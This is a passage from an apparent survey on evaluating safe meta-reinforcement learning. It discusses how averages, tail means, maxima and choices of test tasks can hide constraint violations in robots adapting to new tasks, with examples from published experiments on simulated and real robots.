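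In one of their test problems, which resembles Ni and Kamgarpour's grid, an agent must reach a goal quickly, and the short route crosses a slippery bridge over an abyss. Tasks differ in how hard it rains, which determines how far the agent's movements deviate from what it intended. VariBAD, a standard method that infers the task from experience, learned to take the bridge and occasionally fell. Two versions of VariBAD that optimised the tail mean for the worst 1 percent of tasks took the longer route. One of them, RoML, which trains more often on difficult tasks, also achieved a competitive average return.

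In a second set of experiments, Greenberg and colleagues used simulated running and walking robots whose target, mass or body varied between tasks. They added RoML to VariBAD in twelve environments and to PEARL in six, and repeated every experiment with 30 seeds. Each tail mean covers the worst 5 percent of 1,000 test tasks, or 50 tasks.

| Environment and base method | Tail mean of return without RoML | Tail mean of return with RoML |
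|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah with varying mass, VariBAD | 1,072 | 1,259 |
| Humanoid with varying mass, VariBAD | 1,283 | 1,378 |
| Ant with varying body, VariBAD | 1,365 | 1,368 |
| HalfCheetah with ten varying properties, PEARL | 1,140 | 1,141 |

RoML raised the tail mean in all 18 comparisons but the ordinary mean in only 5. In the other 13, a paper reporting only the ordinary mean would have shown no improvement or a decline. The count of 18 somewhat overstates the consistency of the gains, because the last gain in the table is far smaller than the variation between seeds. Still, these experiments are good evidence that the choice between a mean and a tail mean can decide which method looks better.

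They don't show how often this happens with costs. An experimenter can compute a tail mean of costs from the same per-task records as the average, so it requires no new runs if the test has enough tasks. With the 30 test tasks that Li and colleagues used, the worst 5 percent would be one or two tasks, so the tail mean would hardly differ from the maximum. The worst 10 percent would be three tasks.

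### Total harm and infeasible tasks

An average is the right measure for someone who cares about total harm. Suppose a manufacturer has 10,000 robots, split equally among tasks A to D, and every robot runs one episode a day with its round-4 policy. The mean cost of 18 gives a total of 180,000 units a day. A second method with costs of 5, 8, 12 and 35 in the four tasks would have a mean of 15, reducing the total to 150,000.

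If the cost is electricity and the manufacturer pays the bill, the second method is clearly better. If the cost is minor collisions with residents, the second method raises the cost for the 2,500 households in task D from 29 to 35 per episode, against a budget of 25, and they don't benefit from the reductions in other tasks. The other 7,500 households are safer, which is a serious argument for a regulator to minimise the total when every unit of harm is equally bad. The argument is much weaker if the budget is a promise to each household, as a constraint on every task implies.

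The mean is also more stable than the maximum. If the worst of 30 test tasks had a cost of 59 instead of 29, the mean would rise by 1 and the maximum by 30. The maximum also tends to grow with the number of test tasks, which makes it harder to compare between papers.

The strongest reason not to rely on the maximum alone is that a task may be infeasible, meaning that no policy can meet its budget. Greenberg and colleagues make a similar point about rewards, noting that a fatal outcome is unavoidable in some medical treatments, so optimising the worst case may give no meaningful result. Suppose the budget is 25 and the lowest possible cost in one task is 35. Two methods both have a cost of 35 in that task, but in every other task the first has a cost of 10 and the second has a cost of 34. Both have a maximum of 35, although the first is far safer. The share of tasks over budget and the mean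 clipped excess would both distinguish them.

Randomly generated tasks can be infeasible. In a grid like Frozen Lake, where the agent starts in a corner and each cell is a hole with probability 0.5, both cells next to the start are holes in a quarter of grids. If the agent sometimes slides sideways on the ice, it will eventually fall into one no matter what it does. A generator that discards grids without a route to the goal avoids this case, but on slippery ice a narrow route between holes could still be too risky for a strict limit.

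The theory usually assumes that every task is feasible, meaning that some policy can keep cost within the budget. Ni and Kamgarpour, for example, assume that one policy is safe in every task, which implies that every task is feasible. An experimenter can test feasibility by training a separate agent in each task only to minimise cost, with far more data than adaptation would allow. If this agent gets below the budget, the task is feasible, and a method that exceeds the budget there has failed to meet a limit that can be met. If it doesn't, the task is probably infeasible, though the agent may have learned badly.

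The experimenter can then report the maximum over the feasible tasks and list the infeasible ones separately, with the lowest cost found in each. Omitting the infeasible tasks without comment would be a mistake. If no policy is safe in a certain kind of kitchen, the owner of such a kitchen shouldn't buy the robot, and an average over all kitchens would not reveal this.

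## How training and test tasks are separated

A maximum over test tasks covers only the tasks the experimenter chose. If the agent practised on those tasks during meta-training, finding no violations is weak evidence that it will avoid them in a new home or warehouse. To interpret a violation count, a reader needs to know how the training and test tasks differ, and by how much.

### Reward, dynamics and constraint

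Two tasks can differ in their reward, in their dynamics (how the environment responds to actions), or in their constraint, meaning the cost function or the budget. The expected cost of a fixed policy,

C(π) = E[Σ γᵗ c_t]

depends on the dynamics and the cost function, but not on the reward. If only the reward varies, a fixed policy that is within budget in one task is within budget in all of them. Suppose a warehouse robot has to fetch parcels from a different shelf in each task, but the building and the forklifts stay the same. A test on new shelves then barely changes the safety problem. It can still matter a little, because an adapting agent changes its policy to suit the reward, and a new shelf might stand behind the forklifts. Li and colleagues vary only the reward, both in their two-task benchmark and in the one with 100 training and 30 test speeds.

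New dynamics change the cost of a fixed policy even if the reward and cost functions stay the same. In the grid of Ni and Kamgarpour, a random one of the four moves replaces the agent's choice with probability i, the noise level. An agent walking between two unsafe cells therefore slips into one of them with probability i/2 per step, which is 5 percent at i = 0.1 and 25 percent at i = 0.5.

Whether a new layout of hazards is a new constraint depends on what the agent can sense. Daaboul, Kuhm and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Meta Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, move the hazards between tasks, but their robot has a lidar, which measures the distance to nearby objects. One rule, such as turning away from whatever the lidar detects, might keep it safe in every layout. In Moeini and colleagues' SafeDarkRoom and SafeDarkMujoco environments, the agent knows its own position but can't sense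 the goal or the obstacles, so it learns where an obstacle is by running into it. Each layout is then a new constraint, and some violations during adaptation are hard to avoid.

### Five ways to choose test tasks

Suppose a delivery robot trains with payloads of 5 to 15 kg and brakes more slowly with a heavier load. An experimenter could choose the test tasks in at least five ways.

| Split | Test tasks (invented) | What a low violation count shows |
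|---|---|---|
| Same tasks in both phases | payloads of 6, 10 and 14 kg, all used in training | the agent adapts safely to tasks it has practised |
| New draws from the same distribution | random payloads, drawn as in training | violations are rare on average if future payloads are as common as they were in training |
| Gaps inside the training range | 9 to 11 kg, after training only on lighter and heavier loads | the agent can fill a gap of this width |
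| Values outside the training range | 20 kg | the agent can extrapolate to 20 kg, though perhaps not to 25 |
| A new kind of change | a wet floor | the agent copes with this floor, and possibly with no other change |

The splits further down the table usually make the test harder, but not always. A 1 kg payload is also outside the training range, yet the robot brakes faster with it. Before claiming that a test was hard, an experimenter can run one fixed policy in both the training and test tasks and compare its constraint costs. If they are lower in the test tasks, the agent may look safe there only because violations are easier to avoid.

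A held-out task also loses much of its value once the experimenter uses it to make decisions. Li and colleagues plot test results throughout meta-training, which is a reasonable way to show progress, but anyone who used such a plot to select the version of the agent with the fewest violations would be fitting the agent to the test tasks. Experimenters can avoid this by making such choices on separate validation tasks, like those in Xu and Zhu's meta-training curves.

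### The same tasks in both phases: C-MAML

Daaboul and colleagues presented C-MAML, an early safe version of MAML. Within each task, a constrained algorithm designed to keep the policy's cost under a limit updates the policy. Across tasks, meta-training also penalises the meta-policy's cost, so that adaptation starts from a safer point.

The experiments use a simulated robot that must reach a goal area while avoiding hazards and vases. Daaboul and colleagues generated layouts from random seeds between 0 and 300 and kept those with the goal within a 140-degree arc. This gave 107 tasks in Environment 1, which has nine hazards and one vase, and 106 tasks in Environment 2, which has ten of each. The positions of the robot, the goal and the obstacles vary between tasks, while the dynamics and the cost limit stay the same within each experiment.

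The paper describes meta-training across 106 tasks and then fine-tuning across 106 tasks in Environment 2, and it mentions no held-out tasks. The agent therefore probably adapted to the same tasks it had trained on.

Daaboul and colleagues compared C-MAML with ordinary MAML, a random starting policy and a policy pretrained with a Lagrangian method. They averaged the results over all tasks in the environment. With a cost limit of 5 in Environment 2, C-MAML kept the average cost close to the limit, while ordinary MAML and the pretrained policy adapted faster but had higher costs. They found a similar pattern when they switched the algorithm used within each task to CPO and set the limit to 10. In Environment 1, C-MAML reached its limit of 0.75 after ten updates.

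They also give the costs for two randomly selected tasks in Environment 2, over 11 rounds from before the first update to after the tenth. These can be checked against the limit of 5:

| Starting policy | Task 122: mean cost | Task 122: rounds over 5 | Task 233: mean cost | Task 233: rounds over 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-MAML | 4.6 | 5 of 11 | 13.6 | 10 of 11 |
| Pretrained | 5.7 | 5 of 11 | 44.4 | 11 of 11 |
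| Random | 5.5 | 5 of 11 | 1.3 | 1 of 11 |

In task 233, C-MAML's cost peaked at 31.17, more than six times the limit, then fell to zero in the last round. An experimenter who checked only the final policy would have recorded no violation. The random start had the lowest cost in this task, but it earned a negative return in most rounds, so much of its safety probably came from making little progress on the task.

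Two tasks are too few to estimate how often this happens. But if task 233 was among the training tasks, as it seems to have been, training on it didn't prevent a long run of violations when the agent returned to it. When agents are tested on tasks they trained on, a high violation count is more informative than a low one. An agent that often violates constraints on familiar tasks is unlikely to do better on new ones, but a low count may only mean that the agent memorised what to do in each task.

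Tasks can also repeat when they arrive in a stream, as in the online setting of Yuan, Xu and Zhu. If a stream of 100 tasks is drawn from a set of ten, at least 90 are repeats. Violations could then fall because the agent remembers old tasks rather than because it handles new ones better. Plotting violations on first encounters separately would distinguish the two.

### New draws from the same distribution: the grid experiment

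Ni and Kamgarpour test on newly drawn tasks. For each task in their 7 by 7 grid, they draw the noise level from the normal distribution N(0.3, 0.03), truncated to the range from 0 to 0.5.

The experiment has two phases:

1. In training, Ni and Kamgarpour know the dynamics exactly, so they compute the best policy for each training task with a linear program. They store these policies with the reward and cost that each should produce. They also compute the best policy for i = 0.5, which becomes the safe starting policy.
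2. In the test, the agent doesn't know i. It begins with the safe policy and gradually mixes in the stored policy with the highest predicted reward. If the observed rewards or costs stray too far from the predictions, it discards that policy and tries the next.

The experiments compare this algorithm with three others on ten sampled test tasks. One is the method of Xu and Zhu, which also learns from training tasks. The other two, DOPE+ and LB-SGD, learn each task without a training phase. DOPE+ builds a model of the environment, and LB-SGD is an earlier model-free method by Ni and Kamgarpour. All four start from the same safe policy, and the curves are averages over the ten tasks.

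The main measure of performance is the reward regret,

Σ max(0, R(π*) − R(π_k))

where π_k is the policy in use at iteration k and π* is the best policy that respects the limit in that task. Ni and Kamgarpour report that all four methods explored safely, and that their own had about half the reward regret of the best of the other three.

There are no violations at the start because of how the test is designed. Truncation keeps the noise in every test task at or below 0.5, so no test task can be harder than the one the starting policy was built for. That policy therefore stays within the limit in every possible test task, and sampling 10,000 tasks instead of ten would not change this. Later iterations test whether the agents stay within the limit, because the agents move towards riskier policies and could move too far.

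The argument no longer holds at i = 0.6. The starting policy earns as much reward as the limit allows at i = 0.5. If the limit prevents it from earning more, the policy uses its whole budget of 1.5 at i = 0.5 and would probably exceed it with more noise.

The test also depends heavily on what 0.03 means. The second number in N(0.3, 0.03) could be the variance or the standard deviation, and the description of the experiment doesn't specify which. In their theory section, Ni and Kamgarpour write a normal distribution as N(μ, σ²I), where the second entry is a variance. That suggests that 0.03 is a variance here too, but many authors are inconsistent about this. The two readings give very different tests:

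| Quantity, after truncation | If 0.03 is the variance | If 0.03 is the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation before truncation | 0.173 | 0.03 |
| Share of tasks with noise above 0.4 | 19% | 0.04% |
| Share of tasks with noise above 0.45 | 8% | below 0.0001% |
| Chance that ten tasks include one above 0.4 | 88% | 0.4% |

The share above 0.4 comes from the normal distribution function Φ. With a variance of 0.03, it is

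(Φ(1.155) − Φ(0.577)) / (Φ(1.155) − Φ(−1.732)) = 0.158 / 0.834 ≈ 0.19

On this reading, about two of the ten test tasks would have noise above 0.4, so the experiment would include some difficult cases. If 0.03 is the standard deviation, about 95 percent of tasks have noise between 0.24 and 0.36, and the test would almost certainly include no task near the edge of the family. A list of the ten sampled noise levels would show which reading is correct.

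The safety theorem also applies only to new draws from the training distribution. Its proof relies on having enough training tasks that a new one almost always lies within a small distance ε of one already seen. With γ = 0.9, the theorem requires ε to be at most ξ/1,538, where ξ is the margin by which one policy meets the limit in every task. The theory scales costs to at most 1, which turns the grid's limit of 1.5 into 0.15, so ξ can't exceed 0.15 and ε can't exceed about 0.0001. In this grid, that is a noise difference of about 0.00013, so a new task covered by the theorem is almost a copy of a training task. The experiment may have used a much coarser spacing, in which case it doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. Ni and Kamgarpour leave distribution shift to future work.

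### Gaps and values outside the training range

Moeini and colleagues argue that new tasks are often a weaker test than they appear. For example, an agent might train on goals on the black squares of a chessboard and be tested on goals on the white squares. Every test goal is new, but the agent has practised reaching the squares that share a side with that goal, so it can interpolate.

Each of Moeini and colleagues' SafeVelocity tasks, based on the HalfCheetah and Ant robots, has a speed multiplier between 0.5 and 1.0, in steps of 0.05. They hold some of the 11 values out of training, treat the held-out tasks as unseen but in-distribution, and consider them easier than tasks from a different distribution. A held-out value in the middle of the range is only 0.05 from a training value, unless both its neighbours are also held out. The description does not make entirely clear whether the multiplier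 scales the robot's target speed or its speed limit. If it scales only the target, the safety problem is the same in every task.

Interpolating between training tasks can fail badly when the cost changes abruptly. Suppose a robot trains in a corridor with a pillar on the left or on the right, and learns to pass it on the open side. If a test task puts the pillar in the middle, the average of the two learned paths runs straight into it. Because interpolation can fail this way, a low violation count on test tasks from a gap between training tasks is evidence of safe adaptation, but only for that gap.

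For a harder test, Moeini and colleagues change where the obstacles and goals tend to be. The agent starts in the centre of the map. At a position with distance d from the centre, the probabilities of an obstacle are

P_train ∝ e^(−αd) and P_test ∝ e^(αd)

so objects cluster near the centre in training and near the edge in the test. They prove that the two distributions stop overlapping as α goes to infinity, and describe the shift as demonstrably out of distribution.

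The experiments use α = 0.5, which is far from infinity. In the 9 by 9 grid of SafeDarkRoom, these formulas give an overlap of about 51 percent between the training and test distributions for a single object's position. (The proof in the appendix uses the squared distance instead, which would reduce the overlap to about 0.1 percent.) Whole layouts differ more clearly than single positions, because a map can have 25 obstacles and the differences add up. With the plain distance, then, the test tasks differ from the training tasks in how often positions occur, not in introducing positions the agent has never encountered.

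The shift also makes the agent's first steps safer, though it makes the area around the goal more dangerous. By the same formulas, a single obstacle has a 24 percent chance of landing in one of the eight cells around the start in training, but only a 3 percent chance in the test. If an agent has few violations in its first test episode, that may be partly because it stays in the emptier centre. Counting violations separately for the centre and the edge would show how large this effect is.

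### A new budget, fault or hazard

A test can change something that stayed fixed in training, such as the cost limit that Cho and Sun tightened in Car-Circle-Hazard. Their update rule takes the limit as an input, so a low violation count after adaptation would show that the agent can use a stricter limit it is given, but not how it responds to a new obstacle or a broken wheel.

Moeini and colleagues also vary the budget, but in both training and testing. In SafeDarkRoom, the budgets range from 1 to 15 in training and from 1 to 10 in testing. In SafeDarkMujoco, both ranges are 10 to 50. The same experiment can therefore test budgets inside the training range on layouts from a shifted distribution. An agent's keeping to a budget of 7, which it saw in training, is no evidence that it would keep to a budget of 0.

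Luo and colleagues test MESA on new dynamics, such as a joint that has lost power. Before the test, the agent gets recordings from the test environment, so a low violation count is only weak evidence that it would stay safe under a fault nobody has recorded.

A new hazard is the hardest change to measure. Suppose a simulator assigns a cost when a robot hits a forklift, and the experimenter adds pedestrians to the test without changing the cost function. The robot could knock down a pedestrian in every episode and still have a violation count of zero. To count these collisions, the experimenter has to extend the cost function to pedestrians. The experimenter must also decide whether the agent receives the new cost during adaptation. Providing it tests how quickly the agent learns about the hazard, while withholding it tests whether the agent's existing caution also protects pedestrians.

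### The splits in published experiments

The table lists the published splits, with the important details that a paper leaves out.

| Work | Test tasks | Kind of split |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | environments with unseen dynamics, in five domains | new dynamics, with recorded data from the test environment |
| Khattar and colleagues | one test task, run ten times, after a sequence of similar or less similar tasks | apparently a new task from the same family |
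| Cho and Sun | unseen tasks, and in Car-Circle-Hazard a lower limit | new tasks, plus a new budget in one environment |
| Daaboul and colleagues | 106 or 107 layouts with the same dynamics and limit; held-out tasks not stated | apparently the same tasks in both phases |
| Xu and Zhu | tasks described as unseen, in locomotion and navigation | new tasks |
| Yuan, Xu and Zhu | each task as it arrives in a stream | online, with possible repeats |
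| Moeini and colleagues, SafeDarkRoom and SafeDarkMujoco | layouts with objects near the edge; number of layouts not stated in the main text | shifted distribution, with budgets inside the training range |
| Moeini and colleagues, SafeVelocity | held-out speeds; number not stated in the main text | gaps inside the training range |
| Ni and Kamgarpour | ten sampled noise levels; their values and the meaning of 0.03 not stated | new draws from the same distribution |
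| Li and colleagues, HalfCheetah-Vel | 30 new target speeds with the same speed limit | new draws, with only the reward varying |
| Li and colleagues, HalfCheetah-Fwd-Back | running forwards and backwards | the same two tasks in both phases |

The safety results in these entries are not comparable. Zero violations on 30 new target speeds under one speed limit is a much weaker finding than zero violations on layouts the agent can't see, although both papers can correctly call their test tasks unseen.

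Experimenters can also test the same trained agent on several sets of tasks, since meta-training usually takes much more computation than testing. Ni and Kamgarpour ran their whole experiment on a laptop, so adding test tasks with noise levels of 0.55 and 0.6 should take little extra computation. The results would show how far the starting policy stays safe beyond the noise level it was designed for.

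## How reporting choices hide failures when the tasks change

If an agent meets the tested tasks in different proportions, an experimenter can recompute its violations from existing results, without new runs. But those results may be useless for predicting violations on tasks that the test never contained. Both changes are kinds of distribution shift, but a paper has to report different information about each for readers to judge the danger.

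### When known tasks become more frequent

In the invented example, with a budget of 25, tasks A to D each make up a quarter of the test. Suppose the proportions in use are 10 percent A, 10 percent B, 30 percent C and 50 percent D, and the agent behaves the same within each task as it did in the test.

| Round (invented data, budget 25) | Mean cost, equal proportions | Mean cost, new proportions |
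|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 30 |
| 1 | 23 | 28.8 |
| 2 | 20.5 | 25.8 |
| 3 | 18.75 | 23.5 |
| 4 | 18 | 22.4 |

The mean cost is now over budget in rounds 0 to 2. The expected clipped excess per task, summed over the five rounds, rises from 12.5 to 0.3 × 20 + 0.5 × 30 = 21. The mean rises by a similar amount in every round, between 4.4 and 5.8, so the early rounds go over budget mainly because their means were already closest to it. A paper that reported only the mean cost in round 4 would still make the agent look safe.

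A simple bound covers the general case. Let p_i be the share of task i in the test, q_i its share in use, and v_i the probability of a violation there. If no task becomes more than w times as frequent, then q_i ≤ w p_i for every task, and

Σ q_i v_i ≤ w Σ p_i v_i = wp

where p is the violation rate in the test. The rate in use reaches wp when all the violations come from the tasks that grew the most. Suppose a delivery robot violates its constraint only on icy streets, in half of its episodes there. If 2 percent of the test streets are icy, its violation rate is 1 percent. In a town where 40 percent are icy, w is 20 and the rate is 20 percent.

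The same argument works for any quantity that is never negative, such as the clipped excess. In the invented example w is 2, so the clipped excess can't rise above 25. The argument doesn't work for the signed excess, which can be negative. The signed excess averages −19.75 per task with equal proportions and +5.5 with the new ones, and a reader who has only the signed figure can't derive even a rough limit from it.

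The mean cost can be bounded more tightly. If no task becomes more than w times as frequent, the highest possible mean cost is the tail mean over the worst 1/w of the tasks, because the worst change in proportions puts as much weight as w allows on the costliest tasks. With w = 2, this is the mean over the worst half, which is 35 in round 0 and 23.5 in round 4. A tail mean over the worst 5 percent of tasks, like the one Greenberg and colleagues report for returns, therefore bounds the mean cost for every change in which no task becomes more than 20 times as frequent.

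Readers can't recover any of this from a single average. Suppose a second agent has a cost of 18 in all four tasks in round 4. Both agents have a mean cost of 18 in the test, but with the new proportions the second stays at 18 and the first rises to 22.4. If every task in use is like D, the first rises to 29. If a paper reports the cost for each task, readers can calculate the average for their own proportions.

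If there is no room for every task, the standard deviation across tasks is a good substitute. Call it σ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the mean cost in use is at most

mean cost in the test + σ √(Σ q_i²/p_i − 1)

In round 4 of the example, σ is about 7.0 and the square root is about 0.66, so the limit is 22.6, barely above the true 22.4. The error bands in papers often show the spread between seeds instead, which can't be used to calculate this limit.

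When a paper plots results for a few tasks in separate panels, readers can roughly reweight the results to match the tasks they expect. In the HalfCheetah-Vel test of Li and colleagues, for example, a customer who only wants fast running would encounter targets above the speed limit about twice as often as they occurred in the test. The high-speed panels are more useful to that customer than the average.

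All these calculations assume that the agent's behaviour within each task doesn't depend on the task proportions. This is true if the agent adapts to each task separately from the same meta-policy, but not if it carries experience from one task to the next, as in the online setting of Khattar and colleagues, or if a company retrains the meta-policy for the new mix.

### Tasks the test never contained

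If a task is missing from the test, no finite w exists and the bound is useless. The cost in the worst tested task doesn't limit the cost in the missing one either. Suppose a robot's braking distance grows by 0.1 m per kilogram of payload, and with 15 kg it stops 0.25 m short of a wall. In a test with payloads of 5 to 15 kg, even the worst task has no collisions, but with 18 kg the robot hits the wall in every episode.

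Strictly speaking, almost every task in use is new in this sense, because properties such as friction and joint damping often vary over continuous ranges, as Ni and Kamgarpour point out. A test of thirty friction values leaves out all the values in between, and we normally trust it because we assume that similar values produce similar costs.

That assumption is continuity. In its simplest form, the cost of a policy changes by at most L per unit of distance between tasks:

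C(new task) ≤ C(tested task) + L × distance

If the cost is 20 with 15 kg and L is 2 per kilogram, the cost with 18 kg is at most 26. In the wall example, the braking distance changes continuously, but the number of collisions jumps from 0 to 1, so no finite L can bound the change in the collision count.

The alternative is coverage, meaning that the test includes a task at least as hard as any the agent will meet. In Ni and Kamgarpour's grid, a noise level of 0.5 covers all lower levels. Coverage requires an argument about what makes a task hard, and that argument can fail when tasks change in a way that nobody thought to test.

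As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, derive a version of the continuity bound for robots that learn in simulation. They start from domain randomisation, a common technique that trains one policy on many random variants of a simulator. For a policy π, they prove that

C_real(π) ≤ C_sim(π) + γ L_C D / (1 − γ)

C_sim is the average cost over the simulated variants. D is the average distance between the next states the simulators predict and the actual ones. L_C measures how fast the expected future cost can change from one state to another. With γ = 0.99 and L_C = 1, an average distance of 0.1 could add 9.9 to the cost. Estimating L_C and D requires data from the real system, so the bound can't give a number for a real robot from simulated results alone. The costs in the robot experiments also jump at a boundary, so whether L_C is finite depends on how much randomness smooths the jump.

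They also give a small counterexample in which a policy meets the cost budget in every simulated task but exceeds it in the real one. The agent takes one action and then stays permanently in one of two states. One state gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every step, and the other gives neither. The more rewarding action leads to the costly state with probability 0.5 + ε in every simulator, but with probability 0.5 + 2ε in reality. With γ = 0.9, ε = 0.05 and a budget of 4.95, the policy's cost is exactly 4.95 in every simulator but 5.4 in reality.

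The average, the tail mean and the maximum over the simulated tasks all equal 4.95, so no summary of the simulated results could have revealed the failure. But the policy was exactly at its limit, and the excess of 0.45 goes to zero as ε goes to zero. A safety margin of a tenth would have been enough here, so the example also supports the argument for continuity.

### Why the first rounds are the most exposed

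Designers choose the meta-policy to suit the tasks they expect. In round 0, the agent has no data from the new task, so it cannot correct that choice.

After collecting data, the agent may be very confident in a wrong conclusion. Suppose a robot has trained only on dry floors, where it stops in an average of 1.0 m with a light load and 1.4 m with a heavy one, each with a standard deviation of 0.1 m. On its first wet floor, it stops in 1.6 m. With equal prior odds and normal errors, Bayes' rule makes the heavy load e¹⁶, or about nine million, times as likely as the light one. The robot is then almost certain that it is carrying a heavy load on a dry floor, and it may take the next corner at a speed that is safe only on a dry floor.

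The observation is two standard deviations from the value expected under the heavy load, but Bayes' rule compares only the explanations the agent has. Safety estimates built on the agent's beliefs have the same weakness. Li and colleagues' safety value averages over the tasks the agent considers possible, so it would give no weight to a wet floor unless a training task resembled one.

An agent often recovers as it keeps learning, so a paper that reports only the adapted policy leaves out the earlier rounds, when an unfamiliar task is most likely to cause violations. The omission matters less when the tasks are familiar, because a good meta-policy may be within the constraint budget from the start.

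### Longer poles and wider cars

In *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020) counted failures from the first episode in tasks outside the training range. They compare the situation to an experienced driver's first minutes in a rental car. Their agent, CARL, trains several neural networks on varied environments to predict the result of each action. In the new environment, it plans ahead and updates its predictions as it goes. Its main version gives a lower score to plans that the networks predict will end in a catastrophe.

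| Environment | Training | Adaptation | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart balancing a pole | pole lengths 0.4 to 0.8 | lengths 0.3, 0.6, 1.0, 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5 | the pole falls below the cart, or the cart leaves the rail |
| Car turning a corner | car widths 0.05 to 0.1 | six widths from 0.075 to 0.20 | the car touches the road boundary |
| HalfCheetah with a disabled joint | a random joint in each environment | a joint held out of training | the head touches the floor |
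| Robot hand rotating two balls | ball sizes 0.026 to 0.027 | six sizes from 0.0255 to 0.029 | the hand drops a ball |

Zhang and colleagues count the catastrophes over all of adaptation, which lasts ten episodes in the first three environments. They plot the total for each pole length, car width and ball size, so readers can see the result for each task. They also plot running totals for the most extreme values, which show the catastrophes in the early episodes of the tasks where those episodes matter most.

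One comparison method, which used the same kind of planner without the caution, had few catastrophes when the test task resembled the training tasks. With poles of 1.5 or longer, nearly every method failed in every episode. Testing only the pole of 0.6, in the middle of the training range, would have missed these failures. Averaging over all six lengths would give most methods a failure rate of about half or more, which describes neither the short poles nor the long ones well.

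Caution worked better in the car experiment. At the greatest width, the other methods touched the boundary in nearly every episode, while CARL touched it much less often and improved during adaptation. CARL drove more slowly and took wider turns.

Even this careful measure can hide differences between methods. A catastrophe ends the episode, so the total can't exceed ten, and with the longest poles almost every method was close to ten. CARL kept the pole up for longer before it fell, but only the reward reflects that delay, because longer episodes earn more.

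The reward measure also overstates performance, because it records the best episode so far. On HalfCheetah, a method trained against an adversary, with 20 times as many training episodes as CARL, reached a best reward of nearly 1,200 even though it had a catastrophe in every episode. CARL reached about 1,400 with the fewest catastrophes. If the paper had plotted only rewards, the adversarial method would have seemed a reasonable second to CARL, and readers would not have seen its catastrophes.

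### A new task in every episode

In *Context-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Environments* (2021), Chen, Liu and colleagues changed the environment at the start of every episode. Their agent, CASRL, first trains on a cart and a 0.6 m pole, each with a mass of 0.6 kg. It then has to swing the pole up within a permitted range of angles, while the pole length and the two masses each vary between 0.2 and 1.0. In a second environment, a robot arm has to bring medicine to a patient's mouth without touching the patient, who moves forward and turns their head at random speeds. CASRL infers the current conditions from the steps so far in the episode and avoids plans that it predicts would pass through unsafe states.

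Chen and colleagues measure the violation rate, the share of an episode's steps that are unsafe. They plot it during training and then map it over the range of conditions. For the cart, most violations are in the corners of the map, where the conditions differ most from those in the first phase of training. For the feeding robot, most occur when the patient's head moves forward quickly. Readers can therefore see which tasks are dangerous, and a care home whose patients often lean towards the spoon would know that the robot may be unsafe for them.

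An average would have almost completely hidden the corners. Suppose a corner case is a cart whose three values each lie within a tenth of the range from either end. Corner cases make up 0.2³, or 0.8 percent, of all carts. If half the steps were unsafe for these carts and none were for the others (both figures are invented), the average violation rate would be 0.4 percent. For a workshop that has only corner-case carts, w is 125 and the rate is 50 percent.

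The violation rate can hide failures early in adaptation because it covers the whole episode. CASRL starts each episode with an empty history, so it has to identify the new conditions during the first steps. If five of the first ten steps are unsafe and the remaining 190 are safe, the rate is only 2.5 percent. Plotting the rate against the step number would show whether violations are concentrated at the start. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises CASRL for adapting to current conditions without forecasting how they will change, and observes that most work on adaptation aims to recover performance.

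An agent can also look safe in round 0 of an unfamiliar task because it is too clumsy to reach the danger. Similarly, the feeding robot's violation rate jumped early in training, because the arm had to learn to move properly before it could get close enough to the patient to do harm.

### Hidden obstacles near the edge

Moeini and colleagues trained their method, SCARED, on maps whose obstacles and goals cluster near the centre, then tested it on maps where they cluster near the edge. The policy receives its remaining cost budget as an input. Meta-training penalises the agent only for episodes that exceed the budget, and it raises the penalty when the highest-cost episode does, so a low-cost later episode can't make up for a high-cost first one.

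One plot in the SCARED paper shows the cost of each test episode in order, so the early episodes are visible. SCARED's costs fell with experience in all the environments, which fits the argument that the first episodes are the most dangerous. But the costs of an imitation-based comparison method rose on the Ant robot, so reporting only its first episode would have made it look safer than it was.

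Each point on this plot is an average over test tasks and over 100 different budgets, which range from 1 to 10 in the grid environment, so the points are hard to compare with a limit. An agent that ignored its budget and always had a cost of 5 would stay below the average budget of 5.5, but it would exceed its own budget in about 44 percent of cases.

A second plot fixes much of this problem by showing the highest cost of any episode against the budget. Moeini and colleagues report that SCARED's highest costs followed the budget closely, with nearly all episodes within it. This measure is strict because it includes the first episodes and applies to single episodes, whereas the method is designed to keep only the expected cost within the budget.

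The plots show early episodes, but they average results over tasks, so they can't rule out that SCARED fails badly in a few layouts.

The experiment also included Xu and Zhu's method, which had strictly met the constraints in their own tests. Here it didn't reduce violations during adaptation, and its behaviour didn't change with the budget. Moeini and colleagues attribute this to its lack of memory across episodes, which is plausible when the agent can find an obstacle only by hitting it. The changed layouts can't be the whole explanation, because the method also failed on the SafeVelocity tasks, where the held-out speeds lie inside the training range. A competing team also chose the method's settings, although it did tune them.

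The published curves for the grid and the navigating robots cover only edge-heavy maps, so they show how SCARED performed after the shift but not how much the shift worsened its performance. To isolate that effect, an experimenter would have to run the same agents on new centre-heavy maps too.

### From simulation to real robots

The clearest measurement of a hidden failure comes from As and colleagues, who ran the same policies in simulation and on real hardware, using a small remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot. The car incurs a cost proportional to its kinetic energy when it hits an obstacle, and it also incurs a cost for leaving its arena. The Go1 incurs a cost of 1 at every step in which any joint enters the outer quarter of its range.

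The policies in the SPiDR experiments don't adapt on the robot, so every trial is a round 0, before any adaptation. Policies trained with plain domain randomisation met the budget in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin on both robots. Policies trained with SPiDR met it in simulation and on both robots. SPiDR adds a penalty to the cost wherever the simulated variants predict different next states, so the agent learns to avoid situations where the simulator may be wrong. The results followed the same pattern when a second learning algorithm was tested on the Go1.

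The evidence comes from only five trials per policy on the car and ten on the Go1, and the plots show average costs. Because each robot has only one real task, averaging can't hide a bad task, though it could hide a bad trial. The plots also don't show every kind of harm. On the Go1, a competing method, RAMU, followed its commands in only about 12 percent of trials and fell over in the rest. The cost doesn't include falls, so readers know about them only because As and colleagues reported them separately.

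SPiDR also needs a weight for its penalty. The recommended procedure starts with a large weight on the real robot and lowers it until the measured cost is close to the budget. Each trial is an episode in the new environment, and lowering the weight too far would cause a violation. To their credit, As and colleagues plot the results for the different weights, not just the final one.

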